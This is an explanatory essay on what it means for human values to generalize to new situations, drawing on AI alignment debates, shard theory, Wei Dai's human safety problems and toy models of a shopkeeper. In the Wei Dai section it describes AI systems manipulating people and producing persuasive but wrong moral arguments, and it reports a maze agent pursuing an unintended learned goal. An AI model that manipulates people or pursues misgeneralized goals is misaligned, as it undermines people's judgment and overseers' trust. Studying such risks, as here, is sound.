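# What It Means to Say That Human Values Generalize Well

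## Where the claim comes from and what its words mean

Human values generalize well if they keep guiding people in circumstances unlike those in which people acquired them. The question matters most in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a post by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, describes the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems act in ways humans prefer. Some alignment researchers point to people as proof that a learning system can acquire lasting values. Others think people show something close to the opposite. Much of the disagreement is about words, as an argument on an internet forum in 2025 illustrates.

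### An exchange in 2025

That year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reviews of it in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the forum LessWrong. One of the reviewers, J. D. Pressman, complained in the comments that people criticized him whenever he wrote that "humans don't natively generalize their values out of distribution", which he considers trivially true.

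The phrase "out of distribution" comes from machine learning. Pressman calls something out of distribution for a trained model if the model can't parse it or respond properly to it without being updated. Even if the update solves the problem, the thing was out of distribution for the model before the update. Pressman thinks people are in this position all the time. They reacted badly to the phonograph and rock music, even though their existing values implied they should like them. The reaction faded as they got used to the new thing or began to benefit from it. So something in them had to change first, and he suspects that people may simply be adding new values to the old ones rather than generalizing.

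He concludes from this that if human values generalize only a short way past experience, they cannot constrain a superhuman planner. He argues that copying a person's mind into a computer ("uploading" it) and using its judgment on a superintelligence's strange decisions would not produce sane decisions. He also cites the American founders, who viewed the rights of free white people differently from those of slaves.

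A second commenter, who favors uploading as a route to safe AI, agreed that people do not settle in advance what they will value in a radically new situation. But the commenter argued that they do settle it when the situation arises, and asked, "What else is generalizing?" The commenter saw a person as an online learner, one that keeps learning from each new case. Such a learner has no fixed training period, so the distinction between in and out of distribution barely makes sense. In the commenter's view, the founders either did not truly value freedom for everyone or had never seriously considered the freedom of Africans, perhaps because of mistaken ideas about race.

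A third commenter wrote that whether humans generalize their values "depends heavily on what you mean", and added that how those values extend can only come from humans. Mowshowitz partly agreed with Pressman. He thought the sentence was much closer to the truth than its negation, but not strictly true and certainly not trivial.

Pressman's main evidence supports less than he claims. Psychologists call the effect he appeals to "mere exposure". Gordon and Holyoak (1983) summarize the usual finding that people rate stimuli more favorably the more often they have met them, though they think such experiments probably involve more than a buildup of liking. In a conference poster, *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable*, Pestonji-Dixon and Graf (2018) had 115 participants rate how repulsive they found neutral and negative pictures, after flashing some of the pictures too briefly for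 conscious notice. Participants found the negative pictures more repulsive if they had already been exposed to them, so exposure does not reduce every aversion. Where it does, the change can be explained in more than one way. A listener who hated the phonograph in 1900 and loved it in 1910 may have acquired a new value, or she may have loved music all along and only found out later how much of it the machine would bring into her house.

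### Why anyone looks to people for an answer

People are the only known general-purpose learners that come to care about others, so both hopeful and pessimistic arguments about AI use them as evidence.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a hopeful argument about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the same kinds of learning algorithm as the human brain. He reasons that if humans can do things that eventually lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, the situation is hopeless whatever anyone builds. The argument assumes that humans can succeed, so it gives no evidence that they can. It also requires AGIs with good prosocial motives, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows what code would produce them.

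Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, offers another reason for hope. In this theory, human values are many context-triggered influences on decisions, or "shards", that reinforcement builds up during life. *Shard theory is it true for humans* explains that the same account might apply to AI systems, because developers often train them by reinforcement too.

The pessimists draw a different lesson from the human example. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, an essay published the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, paraphrases them as saying that we can learn little about what a mind will want in other settings from the process that produced it. Someone observing natural selection would have had great trouble predicting that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception. By analogy, nobody can tell from an AI's training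 what it will want once it is far more powerful.

These arguments can both be right about humans. Contraception works against what natural selection favored, but a couple who use it may be acting on what they have always cared about. A mismatch between evolution and people is evidence about how well values can be predicted from the process that shaped them, which is a separate question from whether a person's values last once she has them.

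*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the practical worry for AI designers, which is that an AI's motives must generalize safely to unfamiliar inputs on the first try that matters. The essay argues that this gets harder the less human-like the motives are. But if people's own motives generalize badly, making an AI's motives more human-like is less reassuring.

### What "value" can mean

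Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise call "human values" a flexible expression whose meaning writers often leave to intuition. Writers use the term in at least three senses.

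Shard theorists use "value" to mean an influence on choice. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend whose smile is rewarding. The brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as deciding to visit. Afterwards, when the friend is nearby, the person is more inclined to choose to spend time together. That inclination is the value, whether or not the person puts it into words.

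A value can also be a stated principle, such as "everyone has a right to liberty". People can state a principle sincerely and still act against it. The founders' case is hard to classify because what they wrote about freedom and what they did about slavery point to different values.

Finally, a value can be a place in a ranking of outcomes. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, pairs each outcome with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. People therefore have values about things they have never thought of. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this because people value most things for the sake of other things, here health and an unpunctured skin. In his formula, the total value of an outcome *o* is

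total value of *o* = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every further outcome *x* that *o* affects,

where *r*(*o*) is what the person finds in *o* for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is the expected value of how things turn out with respect to *x* if *o* happens, minus the same quantity if *o* does not happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener in the phonograph example values good music at home at 10 and no music at 0, and finds the machine itself unpleasant, at −2. She believes that owning one would raise her chance of good music at home from 5 percent to 10 percent. The impact is 10 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Adding the −2 gives the phonograph a total of −1.5, so she doesn't want one. Then a neighbor plays her some records, and she revises the 10 percent to 90. Now the impact is 8.5 and the total is 6.5. Her opinion of the phonograph has reversed, but her love of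 music and her distaste for the machine have not changed. Real listeners may have differed from her, but a reversal like this doesn't by itself show whether a value or a belief changed, and Pressman's argument depends on a changed value.

De Font-Reaulx's definition refers to how someone "would judge" an outcome on encountering it, but doesn't specify which encounter counts. The judgment depends on whether it is the person's first encounter with the outcome or their fiftieth.

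A person can keep a value in one of these senses and lose it in another. For example, a village doctor might say that every patient deserves the same care, stay late whenever a frightened patient is in front of her, and prefer keeping a remote clinic open to giving a ministry new offices. Then she takes a job at the ministry. She keeps the value as a stated principle and as a ranking of outcomes, since she still puts the clinic first when asked to compare the two. But she no longer sees patients, and nothing in her day prompts the concern that made her stay late, so the value no longer influences her choices, and she approves the offices when the papers reach her desk.

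An economist who infers preferences from behavior would say that the doctor's ranking changed as well. Smart and colleagues trace the use of preferences in AI training to the same assumption, that an observer can infer values from behavior. That assumption can't account for a doctor who ranks one option higher but signs the other. Without further qualification, a value is best taken as something a person cares about that influences their choices. This influence matters most in disputes about robustness, because a principle protects nobody if it no longer affects what people do.

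Values also differ from rewards. In a brain, the reward function is the set of innate signals that mark experiences as good or bad; in an AI system, it is the code that does this. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* lists pain, eating when hungry and various social drives among the human signals, and says that learning shapes motives out of them. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she expects it to keep the flu away. An observer who mistakes this value for a reward will think she finds vaccination itself rewarding, and will wrongly expect her to keep getting the shot if it stops working. The distinction matters for generalization because a person's innate signals can stay the same for life while the things she has learned to care about change.

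### What "generalize" can mean

Psychologists mostly study how people generalize knowledge. In a review of that work, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) define generalization broadly as using earlier knowledge to respond to things one has not observed before. People do this well in some cases and poorly in others. Seven-month-old infants can recognize a pattern of syllables when it returns in syllables they have never heard. Adults who have practiced two patterns of reward separately can respond very accurately to the sum of the two on the first trial. Yet people also treat curved relationships as if they were straight lines, and large gains on one memory exercise do not improve their performance on a very similar one.

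None of this settles anything about values, because the tasks have right answers that the experimenter knows. A person in a new situation can also understand it but no longer care, or still care but misread it. For values, generalization means that a disposition learned in some situations carries over to situations unlike them, and someone has to decide what counts as carrying over. De Font-Reaulx's "value generalization problem" concerns an AI that must predict the rest of a person's values from the few she has revealed, so the learner is the machine, not the person.

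A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which someone learned something and those in which they use it. It may change only some features of the situation. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that is trained on forks with three to five tines and is then shown one with two or six. The new fork's material, shape and lighting are familiar, but its number of tines is fully out of distribution. Even people might wonder whether it is a fork. The doctor's move was a similar shift. Her country, language and medical knowledge stayed the same, but she no longer had patients in front of her.

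### A complete version of the claim

"Human values generalize well" leaves out most of what would make it true or false. A complete claim has the form:

> Value V of person P survives change C, better than baseline B, as judged by standard S.

V is the value, in a specified sense of the word, and P is the person or group who holds it. C is the distribution shift. B is what the speaker compares human values with, and S is the person or procedure that determines whether the value has lasted, improved or disappeared.

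Some ways of filling in the blanks make the claim obviously true. One example is that an ordinary adult's concern for a close friend survives the friend's move to another city better than her habit of stopping at the café near the friend's old flat, as judged by the friend. Other ways make the claim very doubtful. One example is that an ordinary adult's fairness toward strangers survives her gaining unchecked power over them better than the fairness of officials who answer to courts and voters, as judged by the strangers. Someone could consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, even though both can be summed up as "human values generalize well."

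The schema also clarifies the disagreement under Mowshowitz's post. Pressman uses C to mean an encounter with something new before any learning has taken place, while his opponent includes the learning. Both can be right about rock music, since there they differ mostly over what C means. They do disagree about what follows for a mind that thinks much faster than people do. The commenter who favors uploads would trust a copy of themselves running at ten times normal speed but would not start at a thousand times, and concedes that such a mind gets far less feedback from the world for each thought. If people's values take time to catch up with a new thing, it matters a great deal how much they can do in the meantime, and listeners who hated the phonograph could do very little about it.

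## Which changes the values are supposed to survive

A distribution shift is a change from some starting distribution. For a neural network, that is the training data, which its developers can look up. No comparable record exists for a person, and writers who describe people as "out of distribution" measure the shift from quite different starting points.

### Where people get their values

The narrowest starting point is a person's own life so far, especially childhood. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* gives a practical reason for looking there. Learning within a lifetime happens all the time, and researchers can observe it and intervene in it, whereas nobody can measure precisely how ancestral conditions shaped people's values. This is a good reason to study lifetimes, but it doesn't make a lifetime the correct training distribution, because the influence that is easiest to observe may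 not be the strongest.

A change can also be measured against the experience of a whole culture, which is wider than one person's. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) proposes a framework that places the psychology of acquiring values within cultural processes. A girl who grows up above a shop learns from customers' faces, but she also hears proverbs about false weights and stories of cheats who came to a bad end. Through them she learns from dealings she never witnessed, so a situation that is new to her may be one that others in her culture have faced.

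The widest change is measured from the environment in which humans evolved. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* asks for a scientific account of what people value and why, ideally with a "theory of errors" for cases such as people operating out of distribution. By this measure, much of modern life is already out of distribution, including many childhoods. In *Understanding Childhood Adversity Across Time and Cultures*, an Association for Psychological Science podcast, Ludmila Nunes and Dorsa Amir discuss how a focus on industrialized societies leaves out most of human history. But ancestral conditions also varied, and psychologists disagree about basic facts such as how rare severe deprivation was for children.

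Whether a behavior counts as evidence that values generalize depends on the starting point. Suppose a woman in a city of ten million helps a stranger she will never see again. If her ancestors mostly dealt with people they knew, her kindness has survived a large change from the ancestral environment. But if we start from her childhood in the same city, it is a habit she learned by the age of five, and is almost no evidence of generalization. Anyone who uses the ancestral environment as the starting point when counting modern kindness as a success has to use it for modern failures too.

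Narvaez and colleagues (2022) hold that biology, environment and culture intertwine as each person develops, so no starting point separates them completely. Still, if values are things people learn to care about, the best starting point is a person's own life, including the culture she encountered, because evolution helped to supply the reward function and the learning came afterwards. Modern life is then mostly in distribution for people who grew up in it, though someone's first day as an employer may not be.

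It also matters how far her situation is from the ones she learned in, and whether it falls between them or beyond them. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, the source of the fork example, compares training data to an island. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is like a lake on the island, because familiar cases surround it. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is far out at sea, and so, according to the essay, is a model that learned to be a chatbot and ends up running the world.

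### One shopkeeper and six changes

Suppose a woman has run a hardware shop in a small town for ten years. She gives the right change to people who can't count it, and she tells buyers when the cheaper drill would do. The value to track in this example is her unwillingness to profit from a customer's ignorance.

*Unfamiliar situations and beings.* A coach starts bringing tourists who don't speak her language or know the local prices. Then an old man with dementia starts coming in every morning to buy the same padlock. The value survives if she charges the tourists what everyone else pays and stops selling the man padlocks. It fails if she only ever cared about neighbors, or if she doesn't realize that a man who hands over his money willingly can still be a victim. If she starts selling rabbits, the value may not guide how she houses them, because a rabbit isn't a customer. That would mean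 her concern was limited to customers, but the value she already had wouldn't have failed.

One change that values are supposed to survive is the arrival of new concepts that break up old ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who researches this problem, calls this "model splintering". His example is an AI rewarded for pictures of smiling people, all of which have the word "happy" written on them. While the smile and the word always appear together, the AI doesn't have to tell them apart. Once it can change the writing, it has to work out which one the reward was for.

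The shopkeeper meets the same problem when she opens a website whose software sets a separate price for each visitor. In her shop, the displayed price was true and everyone paid the same. The website's prices are also true, but visitors who know less about drills pay more. Her value survives if she notices this difference and asks what she had cared about, but not if she is satisfied that no displayed price is false.

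Armstrong places such cases on a continuum with trivial ones, such as whether a car in a new color is still a car. A rough test for telling the two ends apart is whether knowing the facts settles the question. The shopkeeper can tell whether she is cheating someone among the tourists as soon as she knows the facts, but she may know all the facts about the website and still not be sure. There may also be more than one good answer. Armstrong observes that the everyday idea of temperature led directly to both the physicist's quantity and the study of how hot or cold people feel. Two honest shopkeepers could likewise reach different conclusions about personalized prices.

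*Altered incentives.* Now her customers and her concepts stay the same, but honesty becomes more expensive or cheating becomes safer. Let *g* be what she gains by overcharging someone, *p* the chance that someone catches her, *c* what it costs her if they do, and *v* how much she minds cheating, in the same units. In a simple model she cheats when

*g* > *p* × *c* + *v*.

Suppose that overcharging gains her 5, getting caught costs 50, and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent. The expected penalty is 10, so she stays honest even if *v* is zero. Prudence alone could explain ten years of correct change under these conditions. Then the town stops inspecting shops, and the chance of getting caught falls to 2 percent. The expected penalty is now 1, so she will cheat unless she minds cheating by at least 4. If she knows this and keeps giving the right change, the value has survived, and an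 observer can also infer that *v* is at least 4.

*Greater power.* She buys the other two hardware shops in the valley and takes the chair of the traders' association. Her customers now have nowhere else to go, and she helps write the rules that define overcharging. This differs from a lower chance of getting caught, because everyone may see exactly what she does and still be unable to stop her. The value survives if she still recommends the cheaper drill to these customers, and fails if she starts to regard whatever she charges as the fair price. Power is a special case because it can also change the person who holds it.

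*Persuasion and manipulation.* A sales representative wants the shopkeeper to push an expensive warranty, so he tries one argument after another and repeats whatever seems to work. Unlike the tourists, whose ignorance only happens to tempt her, he chooses his words for their effect on her. The value fails if he talks her into believing that people who don't read the terms deserve what they get. But refusing to listen to him isn't enough for the value to survive, because he may be right about something an honest shopkeeper needs to know, such as that her scale weighs heavy.

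*Time and reflection.* Her values may also change without anyone pushing her, as she grows older, reads, and lies awake over a sale she made in her first year. She may come to think that she owes customers more than she used to, such as telling them what she paid for the goods. Or the value may weaken until she gives the right change only out of habit. The extremes are easy to tell apart, but in many cases between them people will disagree about whether she has outgrown the value or lost it.

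### Whether one success predicts another

These changes often happen together, but they test different things, so a person can pass one test and fail another. A trader who gets rich may have more unfamiliar customers, fewer inspections and more flatterers in the same year. The unfamiliar customers test whether she recognizes a person she could cheat, while the lack of inspections tests what she does once she has recognized one.

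The gap is widest between ordinary experience and a deliberate search for errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, which should have lain between the two spheres in every direction. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 10 million samples. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were wrong, ending inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network misclassified some points that random sampling had practically no chance of finding but a deliberate search could find.

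By analogy, ten years of honest trading are weak evidence of what the shopkeeper would do after a month with a skilled manipulator. But as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out, image models have weaknesses that people don't share and can still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution. Likewise, a skilled manipulator might corrupt the shopkeeper in a month, but her customers could still be quite safe if she never meets one.

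If values survive one change, that is some evidence that they will survive another change that shares a feature with it. Tourists don't come back and seldom complain, so the shopkeeper's honesty toward them is also partly a test of how she responds to incentives. Failure under one change is stronger evidence of failure under another. If she starts cheating when the inspector stops coming, there is no reason to expect more honesty from her when she owns every shop in the valley and has no inspector, unless something else about her new position restrains her.

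Knowing why she is honest helps most in predicting whether she will stay honest when her circumstances change. If she avoids cheating because she pictures the customer's face on finding out, an observer can predict trouble wherever she no longer sees her customers, such as when she sells through a website or works from a head office or a distant warehouse. A long record of good behavior can't support that kind of prediction unless it includes cases in which her possible reasons for being honest would have led to different actions.

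### Wei Dai's human safety problems

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, argues that people have safety problems much like those of AI systems. Machine-learning systems tend to fail under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different, since the brain also consists at least partly of learned modules and nobody designed it with much foresight. He suspects that people's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it.

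Dai thinks this could go wrong even with an AI sincerely trying to help. It might give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral development can keep up. It might offer new pleasures that part of a person's motivational system can't resist. An AI trying to find out what someone most wants may in effect be searching for adversarial examples to that person's values. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AIs might manipulate people on purpose, and he thinks they would have the advantage, because an attacker can easily check whether the target now holds the desired view, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his 2025 list, includes distributional shift, corruption by power and manipulation as separate entries.

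Rohin Shah, who summarized Dai's posts for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the problems were real and neglected, but in the comments he said he thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick intuitions to be badly wrong outside current environments, but people can also reason explicitly and notice when something is off. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the ancestral one, while image classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward a conclusion they already want. He cited Nazism and cults as cases where human manipulators had got past both checks, and expected the checks to do worse against stronger pressure.

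Another participant trusted instinct over reflection, because a gut feeling may be all that stops a person whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai answered with a case that nobody's instincts have been trained on. A player finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere? Always refusing to switch it off isn't safe either, because that could waste resources that would do more good if used for something else.

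One commenter objected by asking how a person's values could be wrong about anything if those values are the standard. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that anyone who later persuaded them to prefer one would be changing their beliefs, not their values. Dai had no formal answer. He suggested that people apply their values to their mental models of the world, so when a situation is alien enough that the model fails, they have nothing left to evaluate. He also thought some values were less arbitrary than others, and that a person has more reason to hold a value with a deep justification than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain.

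Recognizing a situation in which their values misfire doesn't make people immune to it. A gambler may understand his addiction perfectly well and still lose his house, and people often recognize manipulation only after it has worked. Another reply therefore rested on a false dilemma, that either people can't recognize these situations and the problem is hopeless, or they can and are immune.

Dai's argument makes it likely that human values go wrong somewhere, but it doesn't establish how small the safe region is. His evidence is an analogy and some historical cases, and measurements would be better. If Dai is right, people may be unable to handle a change in one year that they could handle over thirty. One of his proposals addresses speed by having an AI take its guidance from idealized people who live in a safe, familiar environment. Shah at first put more trust in real people with a stake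 in the outcome, because real circumstances would be a distribution shift for anyone so sheltered. Dai answered that the idealized people could seek out new experiences once they were ready, and Shah withdrew the objection.

### The robust values hypothesis

A more hopeful view, which alignment researchers have discussed as the "robust values hypothesis", is that a privileged subset of human values has a broad "basin of attraction". In mathematics, if a rule repeatedly moves a point, the basin of attraction of an endpoint is the set of all starting positions from which the rule leads there. If the basin is broad, people or AI systems could start with rather different values and still arrive at the good ones.

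The hypothesis also requires that the privileged values be a natural category, one that many kinds of learner would find without special help, and that any set of values inside the basin be safe for a powerful system to pursue. The second requirement is about tolerance, meaning that values slightly off target are already good enough and don't need to change. Attraction is different because it means that values reliably move toward the target. If they are dangerous at first, somebody has to keep the process running until they improve.

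A broad basin is also less reassuring if there is another just as broad. Suppose, as a toy model, that each trader tells buyers about some share of the faults in their goods. Each year every trader moves halfway toward the nearer of two customs, mentioning every fault (1) or none (0). A trader who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.8 and then 0.9, while one who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.2 and then 0.1. Each basin covers half of the possible starting points and every trader converges on a custom, but two who start almost alike can end up near opposite customs.

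The history of equality offers some support for the hypothesis. Armstrong traces a fairly direct path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the signers intended no such thing. Here a value did grow to cover people it had left out, but this is only one case, and the people describing it live after the change. Armstrong also doubts that there is a true essence of human value for people to converge on. He thinks people have pieces of values, formed in different environments, that contradict each other when anyone tries to formalize them, though many can extend in decent ways.

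Yudkowsky and Soares give a different argument against the hypothesis in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a supplement to their book. They suggest that empathy began because early humans competing in tribal politics needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a template for someone else's. If so, a mind that predicts people by other means could understand them very well without empathy drawing it toward kindness. This argument mainly concerns whether an AI would find human values natural. Humans all have the template, so their values might still converge.

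Whether people enter the basin of attraction around good values depends heavily on the values and habits they start with. Dai points to people who don't want to hear arguments against their moral beliefs and to leaders who prefer advisers who agree with them. Such people may never enter the basin. One reply to him guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others, and that anyone who started with good enough habits of finding their own mistakes would correct them faster than they made new ones. That seems plausible, but it requires people to start with roughly the right way of revising their values, rather than roughly the right values.

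A fair test would start groups of people with different values, let them learn and argue freely for a long time, and compare the values they ended up with. Agreement wouldn't be enough, because a bad state can also be stable. For example, people with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains might all approve of being in that state. The hypothesis has a few encouraging examples behind it, but nothing close to such a test. Its claim that there is one privileged set of values for people to arrive at has the least support.

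### Robustness is not rigidity

A value can also stay the same and fail because the world around it has changed. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* contains a comment describing this pattern in evolution, where the drives that selection favored are still there but have different consequences in the modern environment.

The shopkeeper could fail in the same way. Suppose that for ten years she has kept customers informed by reading them the safety label on every tin of paint. Then the manufacturer starts printing false labels. If she goes on reading them aloud, her customers will be misinformed even though her practice hasn't changed. To keep them as well informed as before, she has to do something new, such as sending a tin to a laboratory for testing. If she doesn't, an observer who defines her value as reading out labels will conclude that it is perfectly stable, while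 one who defines it as not letting customers buy in ignorance will conclude that it has failed.

Rigidity does protect against manipulation. Dai notes that people who are sure they need no further moral development can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds. People who think they may be wrong can't do this, because the blocked messages might include arguments they need. People who have stopped thinking about their values may therefore be more likely to preserve them than people who still question theirs.

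## The argument from shard theory

An observer who knew why the shopkeeper was honest could predict when she would stop being honest. Shard theory tries to explain human values in general this way, by describing how people acquire them. The resemblance between human learning and AI training gives Quintin Pope and Alex Turner hope, but they claim less about people's own values than readers often assume.

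### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. Most of its circuits start out roughly random, at least locally, and must learn their functions. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, which gives it a model of the world. It also learns by reinforcement, so whatever it was doing just before a reward becomes more likely in similar circumstances.

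Their main example is a baby who enjoys juice. *Shard theory is it true for humans* also uses this example to explain the theory. A value forms in four steps.

The baby waves its arms, happens to grab a juice pouch, and gets some juice in its mouth. An innate reward circuit responds to the sugar. The circuit is crude and responds only to the taste, because the baby doesn't yet have a concept of juice. Pope and Turner argue that genes couldn't wire a reward to such a concept in advance, because they can't determine which brain cells will store it.

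The reward strengthens the activity that came just before it, in this case seeing a nearby pouch and closing a hand around it. Machine-learning researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier steps to strengthen.

The next time a pouch is in view, the baby is more likely to reach for it. This tendency is the beginning of a juice shard, a context-triggered influence that is inactive when no pouch is in sight.

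Meanwhile the baby is learning how rooms and objects behave, so it comes to know that there is a juice pouch behind it. Turning around leads to juice, so credit assignment strengthens turning around too. Eventually the child can imagine several plans, and the juice shard makes the child favor those it expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner call this "bidding". Other shards may bid against the same plan, for instance if it involves taking the pouch from a sister.

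Something like bidding happens in much simpler brains. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions handle actions such as tracking prey, fleeing and mating. Each region sends a signal to a structure called the striatum. The more useful the region's action looks at that moment, the stronger its signal, and the striatum lets the strongest signal through.

The friendship in CHAI's example starts from a friend's smile and grows in the same way as the taste for juice. After some years, the resulting shard can affect plans even when no smile is expected, such as a plan to keep the friend's secret from people she will never meet.

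The theory also predicts when someone's care for a friend will be weak. Turner points out that the circuits behind this care probably formed mostly in the friend's presence, so they are especially likely to activate when the friend is in view. Suppose the friendship shard adds 4 to the plan of helping her move house if she asks in person but only 1 if she asks by letter, and the wish for a quiet Saturday subtracts 2. She gets help if she asks in person (4 − 2 = 2) but not if she writes (1 − 2 = −1). Turner similarly explains that people in the well-known obedience experiments followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat because they had learned to defer in situations like that one. The theory would have trouble explaining deference in situations unlike those, such as around chihuahuas.

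So shard theory gives no general reason to expect values to generalize to unfamiliar situations. A value that has spread only slightly beyond its original context should fail not far outside that context, as the village doctor's did when she moved to the ministry. Planning can extend a value to more situations, because someone who reads the letter can picture her friend alone with the boxes.

It is uncertain how well shard theory describes people. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with work in psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context fits known kinds of learning such as conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value-learning in the brain less local than it suggests. For example, a woman might read that a brand of juice is contaminated and stop wanting it, though it has never made her ill.

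Turner has written that he burned out before he got past the introductory material, and that he turned to experiments because he hadn't confirmed even his basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational goals. He and his students studied a neural network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the team could push it toward the corner by adding a pattern to the network's internal activity. Turner considers the work strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. The mouse's trips to the corner are also an example of a learned goal carrying over to new situations in a way nobody wanted.

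### The existence argument

In July 2022 Turner published an argument for studying how people form values, and credited the habit of thought behind it to Pope. He discussed a standard puzzle in alignment theory, which is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The puzzle is hard even with unlimited computing power, because the program must keep valuing real diamonds when its model of physics changes, and must not settle for fooling its own sensors. Researchers had approached the problem by studying idealized agents that bear little resemblance to any existing mind. Turner compared this to telling a friend who has lost a phone to look at one exact latitude and longitude in South America. Some people already value diamonds, so he preferred to start by asking how they came to do so.

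His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Some people care about things in the world, such as diamonds, friends or animals, and not just about their own pleasure.
2. These people exist, so there must be a full causal explanation of how they came to care.
3. Genes can't install such concerns directly, so much of the explanation lies in what people learn during their lives, starting from crude rewards.
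4. The first artificial general intelligences will probably form values in a way that is closer to human learning than to the idealized agents of alignment theory.

He concludes that anyone who wants an AI to care about something should put a high priority on finding out how people do it.

The first two premises are hard to deny. One reader objected that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry and that their appeal comes from deceptive marketing. Turner replied that he had introspected and felt weakly attracted to the idea of acquiring some. The argument would work as well with a dog or a daughter as the example. The premises about genes and about future AI are much easier to dispute, and the argument needs both, because an explanation can exist without being useful to an engineer.

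Turner admits that people may be too complicated to learn from. In another of his illustrations, an alien says its species solved alignment by training some protein computers but has forgotten how. The alien can't promise that the method works for greater intelligence, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers to examine. Turner thinks many researchers ought to drop everything and examine them. His title called humans an untapped wealth of evidence, which one critic compared to announcing that nuclear forces hold a wealth of energy. That is true but doesn't help anyone build a reactor. A defender answered that people have tried very hard to extract nuclear energy but have hardly tried to study value formation for alignment. Another critic suspected that researchers had thought about the human mechanisms more than it seemed and had concluded that those mechanisms wouldn't scale.

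### What the argument claims about people

People can take the existence argument to support any of these claims:

- A given person's values hold up when her circumstances change.
- The way humans learn reliably makes them care about others.
- Engineers could reproduce that way of learning in an AI and make its results stronger.

Pope and Turner mostly argue for reliable care and for its use in engineering. They say much less about whether one person's values last.

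A commenter who works on extending values to new concepts told Turner that human values aren't particularly stable. The commenter argued that people are too limited to change much, and that they call whatever has stayed the same their values. If they could modify themselves freely and become much more intelligent, the commenter said, other parts of them would stay the same. Turner asked whether anything in his essay depended on stability. He also asked the commenter to imagine a range of pills that rewrite a person's values, and whether someone who understood what each pill did would really choose one that left almost nothing of the old values.

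She would probably refuse the pills, since she would judge them by the values she has now. But this protects her only from changes that she can foresee and refuse. The shopkeeper had no warning of how the pricing software, the lapse in inspections and the friendly salesman would affect her character. Turner does believe that people cope well when new concepts break up old ones. The commenter partly agreed, but insisted that people also often fail at this.

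One defender of the argument wrote that human learning converges on empathy "somewhat" consistently. That may be right, but it is too vague to test until someone says what share of people come to care, about whom, and how much. A critic pointed to the large differences between people, and to drugs that increase empathy or help soldiers suppress it. Another objection is that people learn to cooperate only because others of similar power make them. Turner replied that what matters is the reinforcement that reaches the brain, and that developers can supply an AI with reinforcement regardless of the balance of power.

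Pope compares the engineering task to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes. He says the proposal is to understand what produces care and then, if possible, to produce as much as the job requires, not to copy the median person's degree of care into a superintelligent AI. Turner likewise says he isn't trying to make an "amplified" human.

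They therefore reject the inference that because people are kind, an AI that learned like a person would be kind no matter how much power it had. A list of cruel emperors doesn't refute them, and they haven't shown that any particular person would make a good emperor.

### Ten bits of selection

People differ greatly in how caring they are. Pope takes this as evidence that the process that produces care could work better and that care could be strengthened, while other writers take it as a sign that humans are a poor model for AI.

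Pope measures the difference in bits of selection, where one bit cuts a group in half. Choosing the most caring person out of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits, which is 9.97 for 1,000 people. If care follows a normal distribution, the top thousandth begins 3.1 standard deviations above the median. By Pope's measure, only about ten bits separate an ordinary person from someone most people would consider remarkably good.

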